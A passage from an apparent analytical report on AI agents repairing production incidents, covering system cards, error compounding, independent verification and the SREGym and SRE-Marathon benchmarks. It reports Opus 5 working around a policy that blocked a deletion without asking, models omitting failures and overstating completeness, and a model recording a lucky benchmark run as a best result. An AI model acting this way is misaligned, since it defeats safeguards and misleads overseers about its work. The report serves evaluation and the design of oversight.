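Later models do very well on short tests of checking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a test in which the model has to work out from confusing evidence why a job is failing. A careless investigation would lead it to take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to reach the right conclusion on every problem. It also noticed every planted flaw in a set of data analysis tasks.

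In every problem of the failing-job test, the right decision was to do nothing, so a model could score well just by being hesitant. Anthropic says this is why Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5. Anthropic also called similar tests it ran on Mythos 5 "toy" evaluations and warned that they were less predictive of behavior in long sessions, where these failures are most likely.

In one test of Mythos 5, Anthropic gave models a transcript of coding work with obvious failures, such as failing tests, and asked for a status report or a description of the change. Some requests included praise for a great job. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Mythos 5 left them out much less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8. The rates are probably higher than in normal use, because Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model had gone on to mislead the user.

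The problem persisted in daily use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts" and exaggerates how complete its work is. The model also sometimes repeats actions that are not working, which is a direct risk in an incident. Reckless actions had become rarer, partly because of better training and partly because of stronger controls on destructive tools. In simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Anthropic gave no new counts from real sessions, so outsiders cannot tell how much the 4.6% figure has changed.

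Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November finding that the next model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The finding came from a biology trial in which the model overestimated how new its ideas were, so it is only loosely relevant to repairs.

An agent may also be wrong about what it has permission to do. In one case, Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a production table and a policy blocked it. It considered handing the deletion back to the user, then applied a workaround without asking. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. The descriptions from just before the model acted suggested that it believed the user had approved the deletion, but the transcript contains no such approval. The descriptions may be inaccurate, and the case comes from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged,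 largely from an early version of the model. Still, if a team had asked this agent whether it had permission, it might have sincerely but wrongly said yes.

### How earlier mistakes affect later answers

An agent's context is the text it works from at each step, including its instructions, the output of its commands and its own earlier messages. Any mistakes it has made usually remain there. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether having earlier mistakes in the context leads to more of them.

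Sinha and colleagues used a task that needed no planning or special knowledge. The model received a dictionary that gave each word a number. In each turn it got one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. They judged each update separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit for that step.

To isolate the effect of past mistakes, researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on a later turn. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the whole history was correct, because long contexts are harder to work with. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

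Larger models were no less prone to it. Models that reason before answering were much more resistant and could carry out far more steps in a single turn.

A hypothetical example shows how much self-conditioning could matter over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a 99% chance of getting each one right. It makes 0.5 mistakes on average, and 60% of runs have none. If its accuracy drops to 95% after the first mistake, 60% of runs still have none, but the average rises to 0.92. Errors compound even when no step damages the system, because the extra mistakes all occur in runs that had already gone wrong, which now average 2.3 mistakes each instead of 1.3.

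The result is only indirect evidence about repairs, because adding numbers is much simpler than diagnosing an outage and most current agents reason before they act. But reasoning doesn't supply missing facts. Mythos Preview reasoned at some length before it gave the wrong answer about the API.

A new session removes the old mistakes from the context, but an agent can carry them over in its notes. In the authorship example from the 886 sessions, the code needed two approvals because an agent had written it. Naming a human as the author reduced that to one, and in an earlier session Claude had saved an instruction to always name the human user. It followed the instruction until a permission check stopped it. A wrong diagnosis saved in an agent's notes, such as "the servers are short of memory", could reach the next session in the same way.

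### Why the checker has to be independent

Suppose a check misses 20% of failed repairs, and a team adds a second check that also misses 20%. The chance that a failed repair gets past both is:

(chance the first check misses) × (chance the second misses what the first missed)

If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If both have the same blind spot, the second misses every error the first missed, so the pair still misses 20%.

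Most pairs of checks fall between fully independent and fully correlated. If each check has a 20% miss rate, the combined miss rate is 4% plus 16% times the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 12%, so the second check provides half the benefit it would if the misses were independent.

Adding more reviewers of an agent's logs doesn't help catch failures that look perfect to all of them. If 15% of failed repairs are like this, ten reviewers will still miss that 15%. A different kind of check can help even if it is less accurate. If one reviewer misses 20% of failures, and a crude test from outside the system misses 40% for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. A team with one good reviewer therefore often gains more from a different kind of check than from a better reviewer of the same kind.

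The same arithmetic shows roughly how informative the agent's own report is. In the *Incident-Arena* tasks with several faults, agents declared 92% of their partial repairs complete. The table assumes that half of all repairs work, a working repair always passes, and agents report success after 92% of failed repairs.

| Evidence that the repair worked | Failed repairs that pass | Chance that a repair which passes really works |
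|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 92% | 52% |
| One check | 20% | 83% |
| Two checks with the same blind spot | 20% | 83% |
| Two independent checks | 4% | 96% |

Under these assumptions, the agent's report raises the chance that the repair worked only from 50% to 52%. This is a pessimistic case, because agents find partial repairs especially hard to recognise. If an agent reported success after only 30% of its failures, its report would raise the chance to 77%.

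### Self-review, a second model and direct measurement

**Self-review** takes the least effort. It works best when the agent already has the evidence but has overlooked or misread it, as with the training run and the alert that came before the release. It works badly when the agent has the wrong evidence. Claude could have reviewed its search for errors many times without finding anything new, because it was searching for the wrong name. Agents also tend to review their work only when someone else prompts them to. In several of Anthropic's examples, the model found its mistake only after the user expressed doubt.

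A second model can start without the first agent's history, which should protect it from self-conditioning and attachment to a diagnosis. But if it reads only a summary, it inherits the first agent's mistakes. The alert in the release incident passed through two agents, and neither compared the times. A reviewer should get the raw logs, the list of changes and the original problem, and reach its own conclusion before it sees the agent's. Two copies of one model are also likely to share knowledge gaps, so another copy of Mythos Preview might well have recalled the same outdated documentation. A model from a different developer is probably more independent, although developers train on much of the same public text.

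**Direct measurement** gets new information from the system itself. It answered the question about the API, and running the revenue report exposed a failure that several static checks had missed. A search of the disk found the files that Gemini CLI had reported lost. For most repairs, direct measurement should determine whether the incident is over, with self-review and a second model used mainly to choose what to measure.

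A measurement can still mislead if the agent chooses it badly. Claude searched the live system for one type of error and correctly found none. One safeguard is to run the check before the repair. If it already passes while customers are seeing failures, it can't detect the fault, and a pass afterwards doesn't show that the repair worked. In the ticket shop, a test purchase should fail before the repair and succeed after it.

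The agent must also report every result. Near the end of one optimisation task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, many of which reran identical code in the hope of a lucky time. The code typically took about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded an unusually fast run of 7.473 as "NEW BEST", according to Anthropic. The same habit would be dangerous in an incident. If a broken service still completes 5% of purchases, an agent that tries 20 purchases has a 64% chance of at least one success. If it stops at the first success and reports only that, the broken service will look healthy.

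A team can prevent this by deciding on the test, the number of attempts and the pass mark before the repair starts, and by running the test from a program that the agent cannot change. The program should also count requests that never finish, since those were the ones missing from the logs in the release incident.

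## SREGym, a test of repairing one incident at a time

A fixed test that the agent cannot change is also useful for comparing agents. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built 90 such tests in *SREGym*, a benchmark that appeared in May. In each run, the agent has to diagnose and then repair a single incident on a live Kubernetes cluster, rather than a queue of failures as in SRE-Marathon. Repairs succeeded in 40.4% to 78.5% of runs, depending on the agent and model, and often followed a wrong diagnosis.

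### How the test works

The clusters run small applications, such as a social network, a hotel booking service and an online shop, with simulated users. To start an incident, a program introduces a real defect, such as a wrong network port, a missing setting or a disk that returns errors. The agent then has 30 minutes, during which it can read performance figures, logs and traces (records of a request's path through the services) and run commands that change the cluster.

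The agent first submits a written diagnosis, and later reports that it has finished the repair. Nobody tells it whether the diagnosis was right. A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions on whether the diagnosis names the right component, the right defect and the right extent of the damage. To pass, a diagnosis needs seven yes answers. The model's grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

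Separate programs grade the repair by checking that the defect is gone and that the system is healthy, including whether users' requests succeed. A test that checks only alerts is easier to pass without fixing the defect. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in an earlier benchmark, ITBench, by restarting services in a loop, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place.

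Half of the runs also include noise, meaning unrelated disturbances that end without repair. For example, one copy of a service might crash and restart, or the network might drop a few requests. The benchmark starts two disturbances every five minutes, and each lasts two minutes.

### Results with and without noise

Clark and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and STRATUS, the SRE agent that undoes failed repairs. They ran STRATUS with two models, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times with noise and three times without.

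| Agent and model | Right diagnosis, no noise | Right diagnosis, noise | Successful repair, no noise | Successful repair, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |

Noise lowered the diagnosis rate by 10 or 11 percentage points for three of the four combinations. The rate for Kimi K2.5 fell by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. Most repair rates did not fall much, but the rate for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 fell by 17 points. Clark and colleagues found that it often ran out of time when there was noise.

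The agents did much worse on 13 problems involving kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks had left out. Without noise, Codex diagnosed and repaired 58% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 15% of these 13. In one of the 13, a disk occasionally failed to return data. Across nine runs without noise, no agent identified the disk as the cause or proposed inspecting it. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's error handling.

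### Stopping at the first plausible fault

Clark and colleagues found that all the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause of the incident. In one problem, the online shop's front page service lacked a setting it needed to send requests. STRATUS noticed another service's low memory limit, and Claude Code focused on the system that collects traces. Neither agent inspected the front page service in any run.

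On average, the agents ran between 19 and 28 read-only commands before their first change, depending on the combination. But once an agent had written down a suspected cause, it tended to interpret later evidence as support for that cause. More reading helps only if the agent also looks for evidence that would rule out its theory.

In another problem, someone had changed a database's password, so a service that depended on the database kept crashing. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory, although they had seen that the service could reach the database over the network but then failed to connect to it, which suggests a rejected password. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password as a possible cause but still blamed memory.

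In both problems, the low memory limit was normal for the application and was there before the failure. An agent could have dismissed it by asking what had changed. Clark and colleagues think a human engineer would have considered several explanations at once, but they did not test any engineers. Roblox's staff also pursued several wrong diagnoses.

### Newer models

By October 2026, newer models had solved SREGym-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark with 17 faults. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition's agent correctly diagnosed and repaired every fault when it used GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The best published score for Claude Sonnet 5 was 45.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each reached 76.5%. These scores come from several agents, so they do not isolate the effect of the model.

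A perfect score on 17 faults doesn't rule out failures on others, since an agent that could handle only 84% of similar faults would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. Rachleff and colleagues say that agents investigating real incidents still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to investigate further. Cognition therefore runs a second agent that reviews the first one's reasoning and looks for contrary evidence it has dismissed.

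Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* supports the same conclusion. It gives agents 50 gigabytes of data from a system of 19 services and covers 1,079 incidents. The best models tested found the true cause 25% of the time, and models named an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. The largest application in SREGym has 40 services, while big companies commonly run thousands.

A much simpler method can also diagnose some of the SREGym-Lite faults. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that collects evidence from the cluster and passes it to Jev, a model that can only choose from a list of options. The method got 80 of 105 diagnoses right on an earlier set of 21 faults, without any language-model agent. It took a median of 14.6 seconds and made no repairs.

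The method diagnosed each fault five times, and its diagnoses were either all right or all wrong. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 76% chance of success, only about 5 of the 21 faults would have had such consistent results. Repeating a failed diagnosis therefore never helped. A language-model agent probably varies more between attempts.

### Repeated attempts after a wrong diagnosis

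Repairs in SREGym still succeeded in 22% to 62% of runs after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 68% to 89% after a correct one. The rates varied with the combination of agent and model and with the noise. In the runs without noise, about three in ten of the successful repairs by STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 followed a wrong diagnosis.

Clark and colleagues saw this happen in two ways. In some runs, the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy that worked, without understanding why. In others, the agent saw that its repair hadn't fixed the failure, revised its theory and tried again.

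Clark and colleagues also counted repair attempts for STRATUS. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one. The last two columns of the table show the average number of read-only commands during the repair divided by the average number of attempts.

| Model and conditions | Attempts after a right diagnosis | Attempts after a wrong diagnosis | Reads per attempt, right diagnosis | Reads per attempt, wrong diagnosis |
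|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, no noise | 1.88 | 3.82 | 9.2 | 17.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, noise | 1.55 | 1.61 | 8.5 | 13.4 |
| Kimi K2.5, no noise | 1.79 | 1.90 | 10.8 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5, noise | 1.56 | 1.51 | 10.5 | 14.0 |

In the runs with the most repair attempts, the agent also checked the system most between attempts. This supports the hopeful interpretation that a wrong first diagnosis matters less if the agent keeps checking and can revise its diagnosis. The results with noise give some further support. Noise cut Sonnet 4.6's attempts after a wrong diagnosis from 3.82 to 1.61, and the share of those repairs that succeeded fell from 62% to 44%. But noise could have lowered both numbers for other reasons, including the shortage of time.

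The less hopeful reading is that a wrong start leads to more interventions, each of which can do harm. If one attempt in five were harmful, as in the illustrative model of repeated fixes, 1.88 attempts would include 0.38 harmful ones on average and 3.82 would include 0.76. The true gap could be wider, because a repair aimed at the wrong fault is more likely to damage something healthy. SREGym's grade depends on the system's final state, so a run can pass even if an earlier attempt temporarily made the failure worse, which customers of a real service would have experienced.

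Only one row in the table shows a large gap in attempts, so the results don't show that every agent doubles its interventions after a wrong diagnosis. The extra attempts may also come from the incident itself rather than the wrong diagnosis, since a confusing incident is harder both to explain and to repair. Some of the diagnoses marked wrong were close. An agent that got six of the nine questions right failed the diagnosis test, but it may have known enough to make the repair.

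### Failures that outlast their trigger

Observing the result of each attempt is less informative in a metastable failure, in which a feedback loop keeps a system broken after the trigger has ended. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises a study of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, in which the most common feedback loop came from retries, where a program repeats a request that got no answer in time.

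The same paper gives an example. A server can handle about 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A brief problem slows its replies, so each sender gives up waiting and resends its request. The server now receives 560 requests a second, nearly twice what it can handle, so its replies stay late and the retries continue. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes how the queues in such a system stay full and the server does almost no useful work long after the original problem is gone.

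SREGym includes an extreme version in its hotel booking service. The services wait only 50 milliseconds for a connection and retry up to 30 times, while users send 3,000 requests a second. The benchmark then briefly overloads the processors. Connections take longer than 50 milliseconds, so all the services start to retry at once. In the worst case, each request becomes 31 attempts, or 93,000 a second. After the benchmark stops overloading the processors, the retries keep the services too busy to answer in time, which causes more retries.

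An agent that deals with the overloaded processors will see no improvement, because the retries now sustain the failure. In SREGym's metastable problems, correcting the faulty application setting is not enough either, because a limit on processors or memory leaves the system little room to recover, and it needs a restart to clear the accumulated work. An agent that changes the setting, sees no benefit and changes it back has undone a correct repair, as in the ticket shop with two faults.

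The agents usually found the faulty setting but rarely found the limit, because it produces no error messages. Codex found the limit once, but then dismissed the setting as a side effect. No agent explained how the two interacted. Some agents still restored service by correcting the setting and restarting the affected services, which is another way a repair can succeed after a failed diagnosis.

In one run, an agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that a network rule was delaying messages by 150 milliseconds in each direction. There was no such rule, and the cause was a setting that made programs spend too much time clearing unused memory. The agent never looked at that setting. It proposed repairs to the nonexistent rule and never restarted the programs.

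An agent can also start a metastable failure. In simulations of a retrying system, *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) compares a surge in traffic that the system absorbs with one that starts a lasting collapse. If an agent restarts many services together, they may all reconnect at once and create such a surge. A repair that worked last time is not necessarily safe, because the same restart might be harmless at night but cause a collapse at midday.

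### Deming's funnel and noisy alerts

Reacting to every disturbance can make a system less stable, even when nothing is wrong. The statistician W. Edwards Deming devised an experiment to show this. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to get it to stop as close as possible to a target. The marble rolls a little differently each time, even if the funnel stays still.

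Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes four rules from Deming's 1986 book for aiming the funnel. One is to aim the funnel at the target and leave it there. Another is to correct fully for every miss. If the marble stops 2 centimetres to the right, the experimenter moves the funnel 2 centimetres to the left.

Let *p*ₖ be the funnel's distance from the target at drop *k*, and let *e*ₖ be the random deviation of that drop. The deviations are independent, average zero and have variance *s*² (their average squared size). The marble stops at

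*z*ₖ = *p*ₖ + *e*ₖ

If the funnel stays on target, *p*ₖ is always zero and the variance of the misses is *s*². If the experimenter corrects fully, the funnel's next position is

*p*ₖ₊₁ = *p*ₖ − *z*ₖ = −*e*ₖ

and the next marble stops at

*z*ₖ₊₁ = *e*ₖ₊₁ − *e*ₖ

Each miss is now the marble's own random deviation minus the previous marble's. The variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the misses have variance *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*². The typical miss is therefore about 41% larger than if the experimenter had done nothing.

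The result changes if the funnel is off target. If it is off by a distance *d*, leaving it alone gives an average squared miss of *s*² + *d*², while full correction gives 2*s*² from the second drop onwards. Correction is better whenever *d* is larger than *s*. Watching several drops and then correcting once by their average is better still. If the experimenter watches *n* drops first, the average squared miss for later drops is *s*² + *s*²/*n*, which is 1.25*s*² when *n* is four.

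In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, Macgregor (1990) objects that purely random variation of this kind is uncommon in continuous-process industries, where active adjustment has worked very well for decades. Computer systems can also benefit from routine adjustment, such as adding servers as traffic grows during the day.

The analogy fits alerts that come from passing noise. An agent that restarts a service after every brief slowdown adds disruption without removing a fault. SREGym's disturbances end on their own after two minutes, so an agent that tries to repair one will often see it disappear and conclude that the repair worked. If the agent waited three minutes before acting, it would see the disturbance end without a repair. Advantive's *Statistical Process Control 101* recommends learning a process's normal behaviour before adjusting it. Doing so would also help with a permanent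 oddity such as the low memory limits.

But an incident involves a real fault, so leaving the system alone may be the worst choice. Repeated changes can also do more harm than they do in the funnel experiment under full correction, where each adjustment cancels the one before and the variance stays at 2*s*² however long the experiment lasts. Error compounding is closer to another of Deming's rules, aiming each drop at the spot where the last marble stopped. The deviations then add up, and the variance at drop *k* is *k* × *s*². An agent does something similar if it treats the state left by its last fix as normal. A record of the system from before the first change gives the agent a fixed target.

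## SRE-Marathon, a test of repairing many failures under pressure

To judge whether an agent should have left a failing system alone, we need to know how the failure would have gone without the agent. SRE-Marathon, a benchmark from September 2026, ran the same schedule of faults with an agent and without one (the no-action baseline), and counted how many user requests were affected in each run.

The agents repaired almost nothing. Several appeared to leave users worse off than they would have been with no agent, but the evidence that the agents caused this harm is weak.

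### Sixty faults in an hour

SRE-Marathon introduces about sixty overlapping faults in an hour, whereas Clark and colleagues gave agents one incident at a time. A program calls the agent every 120 seconds and gives it 110 seconds to work, so about two new faults appear between calls. At each call the agent gets the full history of alerts and a folder where it can keep notes. The program eventually removes each fault, whether or not the agent has repaired it.

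The faults come from a catalogue of 700 for three demonstration applications (two online shops and a train ticket service). Some are simple, such as a service with no running copies. Others are defects in new code released through the normal process. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects valid prices below one dollar.

The designers tested ten methods. Runbook uses no AI and follows a fixed table that maps each type of alert to one action, such as a rollback for a high error rate. The other nine use a language model. Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents, while Keep-agent groups alerts by fixed rules and asks the model only once per call for diagnoses and repairs.

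Each of the nine ran with two models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The designers chose inexpensive models because operations teams handle many alerts every day. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) calls Luna the company's "fastest and most affordable model". The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest agents, some of which had solved every fault in SREGym-Lite by October.

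### How the score works

Each fault can earn credit at three stages:

- **Correlated (*a*):** the agent groups an alert from the fault into an incident of its own.
- **Located (*b*):** the agent names the right service and the exact item at fault, such as a setting or a piece of code.
- **Repaired (*c*):** the agent's repair works and lasts until the program removes the fault.

Each letter is 1 if the agent passes that stage and 0 if it doesn't. A later stage counts only if the agent also passed the earlier ones:

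credit for one fault = (*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3

The score is the average credit across all faults, multiplied by 100. The designers illustrate it with a run of four faults.

| Fault | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, a rollback restores the service and it stays healthy | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | No, right service but wrong item | No, a restart helps but the symptom returns | 1/3 |
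| 3 | No, the agent put its alert in fault 2's incident | No | No, the service recovers only when the program removes the fault | 0 |
| 4 | No | No | No | 0 |

The total credit is 1⅓, and dividing it by the four faults gives a score of 33.3. If the agent had also tried a forbidden operation, such as reading stored passwords, the score would have halved to 16.7. None of the ten methods tried a forbidden operation.

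An agent can score quite well without repairing anything. One that correlated every fault and did nothing else would get 33.3. ORBIT, an agent the test's designers built, never changed the system and still scored 25.6 with Kimi K2.5.

### The right service and the wrong remedy

Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 scored highest, with 41.3 out of 100, and Runbook came second with 33.5. Both earned much of their score by grouping alerts according to fixed rules.

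Runbook repaired the largest share of faults while they were active, at just 2.4%. Only Keep-agent took any fault successfully through all three stages. It did so for one of 57 faults in a run with Kimi K2.5 and two of 59 in a run with Luna.

A repair rate this low could mean the agents did nothing or did the wrong things. To find out, the designers checked which service each action touched in the Kimi K2.5 runs. ORBIT took no actions, and OpsMem, a diagnosis method, took only five in three runs. Every other method kept acting through most of the hour, and more than half of its actions reached a service that had a live fault.

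However, the agents usually chose the wrong remedy. ReAct, a standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults it never repaired. OpenSRE, an open-source SRE agent, took 30 actions, 28 of them on faults it never repaired. Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in single incidents, where models often chose an invalid repair even after correctly identifying the fault.

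In one episode, Claude Code tried wrong remedies until it was too late for the right one to work. A service in one of the shops had a bad image tag, the label Kubernetes uses to select which version of the software to run. The right remedy was a rollback. Claude Code identified the service but first tried two configuration changes, which had no effect, and then a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It rolled the service back at minute 52. The program removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect, so the repair earned no credit.

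Keep-agent faced the same type of fault in another shop while four other faults were active. It rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered within another five minutes. The program removed the fault two minutes later. If Keep-agent had first spent five minutes on other fixes, it would probably have run out of time too.

Claude Code's failed changes delayed the rollback, but nothing suggests that they damaged the shop. In a real incident, the fault would still have been there at minute 54 and the rollback would probably have worked, but the outage would have lasted longer than necessary. That delay is a reason to try the reversible fix most likely to work first.

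### Harm compared with no action

SRE-Marathon measures harm by counting degraded requests, such as those that end in an error:

degraded requests = sum over time of (requests per second × share degraded)

degradation level = (degraded requests with the agent) ÷ (degraded requests without it)

In the designers' example, a service receives 10 requests a second. The share of degraded requests rises steadily from zero to 20% over one minute, then falls back to zero over the next. The average share is 10%, so 120 of the 1,200 requests are degraded. If the no-action run had 240 degraded requests, the degradation level is 50%, and the agent has halved the harm to users. If the agent's run had 300 degraded requests instead of 120, the level would be 125%, and users would have been better off without the agent.

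This measures harm better than counting failed repairs does, because a failed repair may do no damage and a successful one may follow an hour of unnecessary disruption. It also accounts for failures that resolve on their own.

| Method | Degradation level, Kimi K2.5 | Degradation level, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 86.9% | 100.8% |
| Keep-agent | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| ORBIT | 92.8% | 98.6% |
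| OpenSRE | 99.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Code | 103.1% | 80.7% |
| OpsMem | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| COCA | 132.3% | 87.6% |
| RAG | 150.5% | 93.5% |

With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine AI methods exceeded 100%. The highest was RAG, which gathers logs and traces automatically and then asks the model for a single plan. With Luna, only ReAct did, by less than one percentage point. Runbook, which uses no model, was at 111.0%.

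### Did the agents cause the harm?

With Kimi K2.5, methods that took more actions didn't generally have worse results. If agents had often made the failures worse, we would expect the opposite, since methods that acted more would have had more chances to do damage.

| Method, Kimi K2.5 where it uses a model | Actions in three runs | Degradation level |
|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | 0 | 92.8% |
| OpsMem | 5 | 124.3% |
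| OpenSRE | 30 | 99.7% |
| ReAct | 46 | 86.9% |
| RAG | 68 | 150.5% |
| Keep-agent | 69 | 92.1% |
| Runbook | 179 | 111.0% |

ORBIT's result is the clearest evidence of chance variation between runs. ORBIT changed nothing, so its level would have been exactly 100% if the runs were repeatable, but it appeared to help users by 7.2 points. OpsMem took five actions and appeared to harm users by 24.3 points. Its actions could have caused that harm, since one bad action can cause a serious outage, but differences between runs are at least as plausible an explanation.

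RAG and Keep-agent are useful to compare because they use the same prompt, evidence-gathering method and plan format, and differ mainly in how they group alerts. They took almost the same number of actions, and nearly half of each method's actions touched no service with a live fault, yet their degradation levels are 58 points apart. Either a few of RAG's actions did a lot of damage, or much of the gap is luck.

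The baseline is also uncertain, because the designers made only one no-action recording per release of the benchmark. If that recording happened to have 10% fewer degraded requests than usual, an agent with no effect would average 111%. An error like this would shift every method's results on an application in the same direction, so it could explain why many results exceed 100%, but not the gap between RAG and Keep-agent.

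Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much identical runs of coding agents can differ. They collected 60,000 runs, repeating each set-up ten times on the same 500 tasks. Success rates for the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's output. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences led to different solutions. Each figure in SRE-Marathon averages only three runs, one per application, and its live systems add further variation.

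Nobody has measured how much the degradation level varies from run to run. Suppose its standard deviation is 25 points. The average of three runs would then have a standard deviation of 25/√3, or about 14 points, and an agent with no effect would usually average between 72% and 128%. Only RAG, COCA and Codex with Kimi K2.5 fall outside this range. If the true variation is much smaller, as ORBIT's two results might suggest, more of the high levels would reflect real harm.

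Seven of the nine methods also did worse with Kimi K2.5 than with Luna, so the choice of model may matter. But one of the seven is OpsMem, which barely acted with Kimi K2.5. The results are a good reason to suspect harm, especially from RAG, but they don't establish it. Several no-action runs for each application would show how much the level varies without any agent, and several runs of each method would then show whether its average really differs.

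### Comparing the system before and after an action

Harm can also be measured against the state of the system in the minute before the agent's first action, as in *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026). That paper counts an action as harmful if errors or delays get more than 10% worse for more than 30 seconds. It excludes the first five seconds after an action, since a restart normally causes a brief disruption.

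By this measure, agents with unrestricted tools did harm in 90% of 30 live incidents. Agents that could choose only from seven approved types of action, which a separate program checked and carried out, did no harm in 90 similar incidents. The agents used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so the 90% figure is a poor estimate for today's agents. The difference between restricted and unrestricted tools is more likely to hold.

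This method links harm to a particular moment, which SRE-Marathon's total can't do. But it can wrongly attribute harm to an agent when a failure was already getting worse. It would also count a repair as harmful for slowing the service for 40 seconds, even if the repair ended an hour-long outage. With enough runs, the no-action baseline handles both cases correctly, so the two methods work best together.

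Kubernetes restarts crashed programs automatically, so they can recover even if an agent does nothing. Bindschaedler compared this automatic restart with the restricted agent in 15 incidents. For services that receive requests directly from users, recovery took 73.4 seconds with the agent and 75.1 seconds without it. For other services, it took about 23 seconds with the agent and 10 without, because the agent spent 13 seconds deciding what to do. Even if an agent chooses the right action, it can leave users worse off by delaying a recovery that would have happened anyway.

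### What agents do as faults pile up

As failures accumulated in SRE-Marathon, the agents mostly filed more incident reports rather than rushing into unverified fixes. Over the run, ReAct's reports with Kimi K2.5 rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per call, while the commands it used to inspect the system rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. ORBIT's reports rose from 13.3 to 152.2. Codex also reported more, but it inspected the system less.

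No method averaged more than 5.3 attempts to change the system per call in any ten-minute period. By the last ten minutes, only RAG and Keep-agent still averaged at least one per call. Some of the increase in reports is expected when more incidents are open, but every call has the same time limit, so an agent that spends more time on reports has less left for checks and repairs.

The designers also tested ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on shorter schedules with fewer faults.

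| Faults per run | Runs | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Passed all three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.728 | 0.283 | 0.183 | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.079 | 0.006 | 0% | 25.4 |

The share of faults the agent repaired fell from half to about one in 175, although its ability to group alerts hardly changed. With ten faults, the agent already responded to 56% of them with an action that failed to repair them.

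In the runs with five faults, the agent repaired 15 of 30 faults but correctly located only 6, so at least nine repairs came without a diagnosis that the benchmark accepted. Some of the rejected diagnoses may have been right but worded differently from the names on the benchmark's list. But the result fits the evidence from SREGym that repairs can succeed after a wrong diagnosis, at least when the agent has time to try again.

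Time is also the main reason these runs don't isolate the effect of load. In the short runs, every fault stayed until the end, so the agent could keep trying. In the long runs, a fault might disappear after ten minutes, or about five calls. The short and long runs also differed in hardware, benchmark release, faults and the interval between calls. Any of these differences could have affected the repair rate, although the fall from 50% to 0.6% is so large that load and time together probably explain much of it.

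### Separating load from time pressure

Experiments with video games show how to separate the effects of difficulty and time pressure. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on three games. The researchers changed the difficulty while keeping the time per move fixed, then changed the time while keeping the difficulty fixed. They ran each agent 32 times at every setting and scored it from 0 to 1.

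The scores of agents that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as they got less time. Agents that reacted quickly coped with the time limits, but their scores fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. Load and time pressure can therefore cause different agents to fail, and a test that changes both together can't show which one caused a failure.

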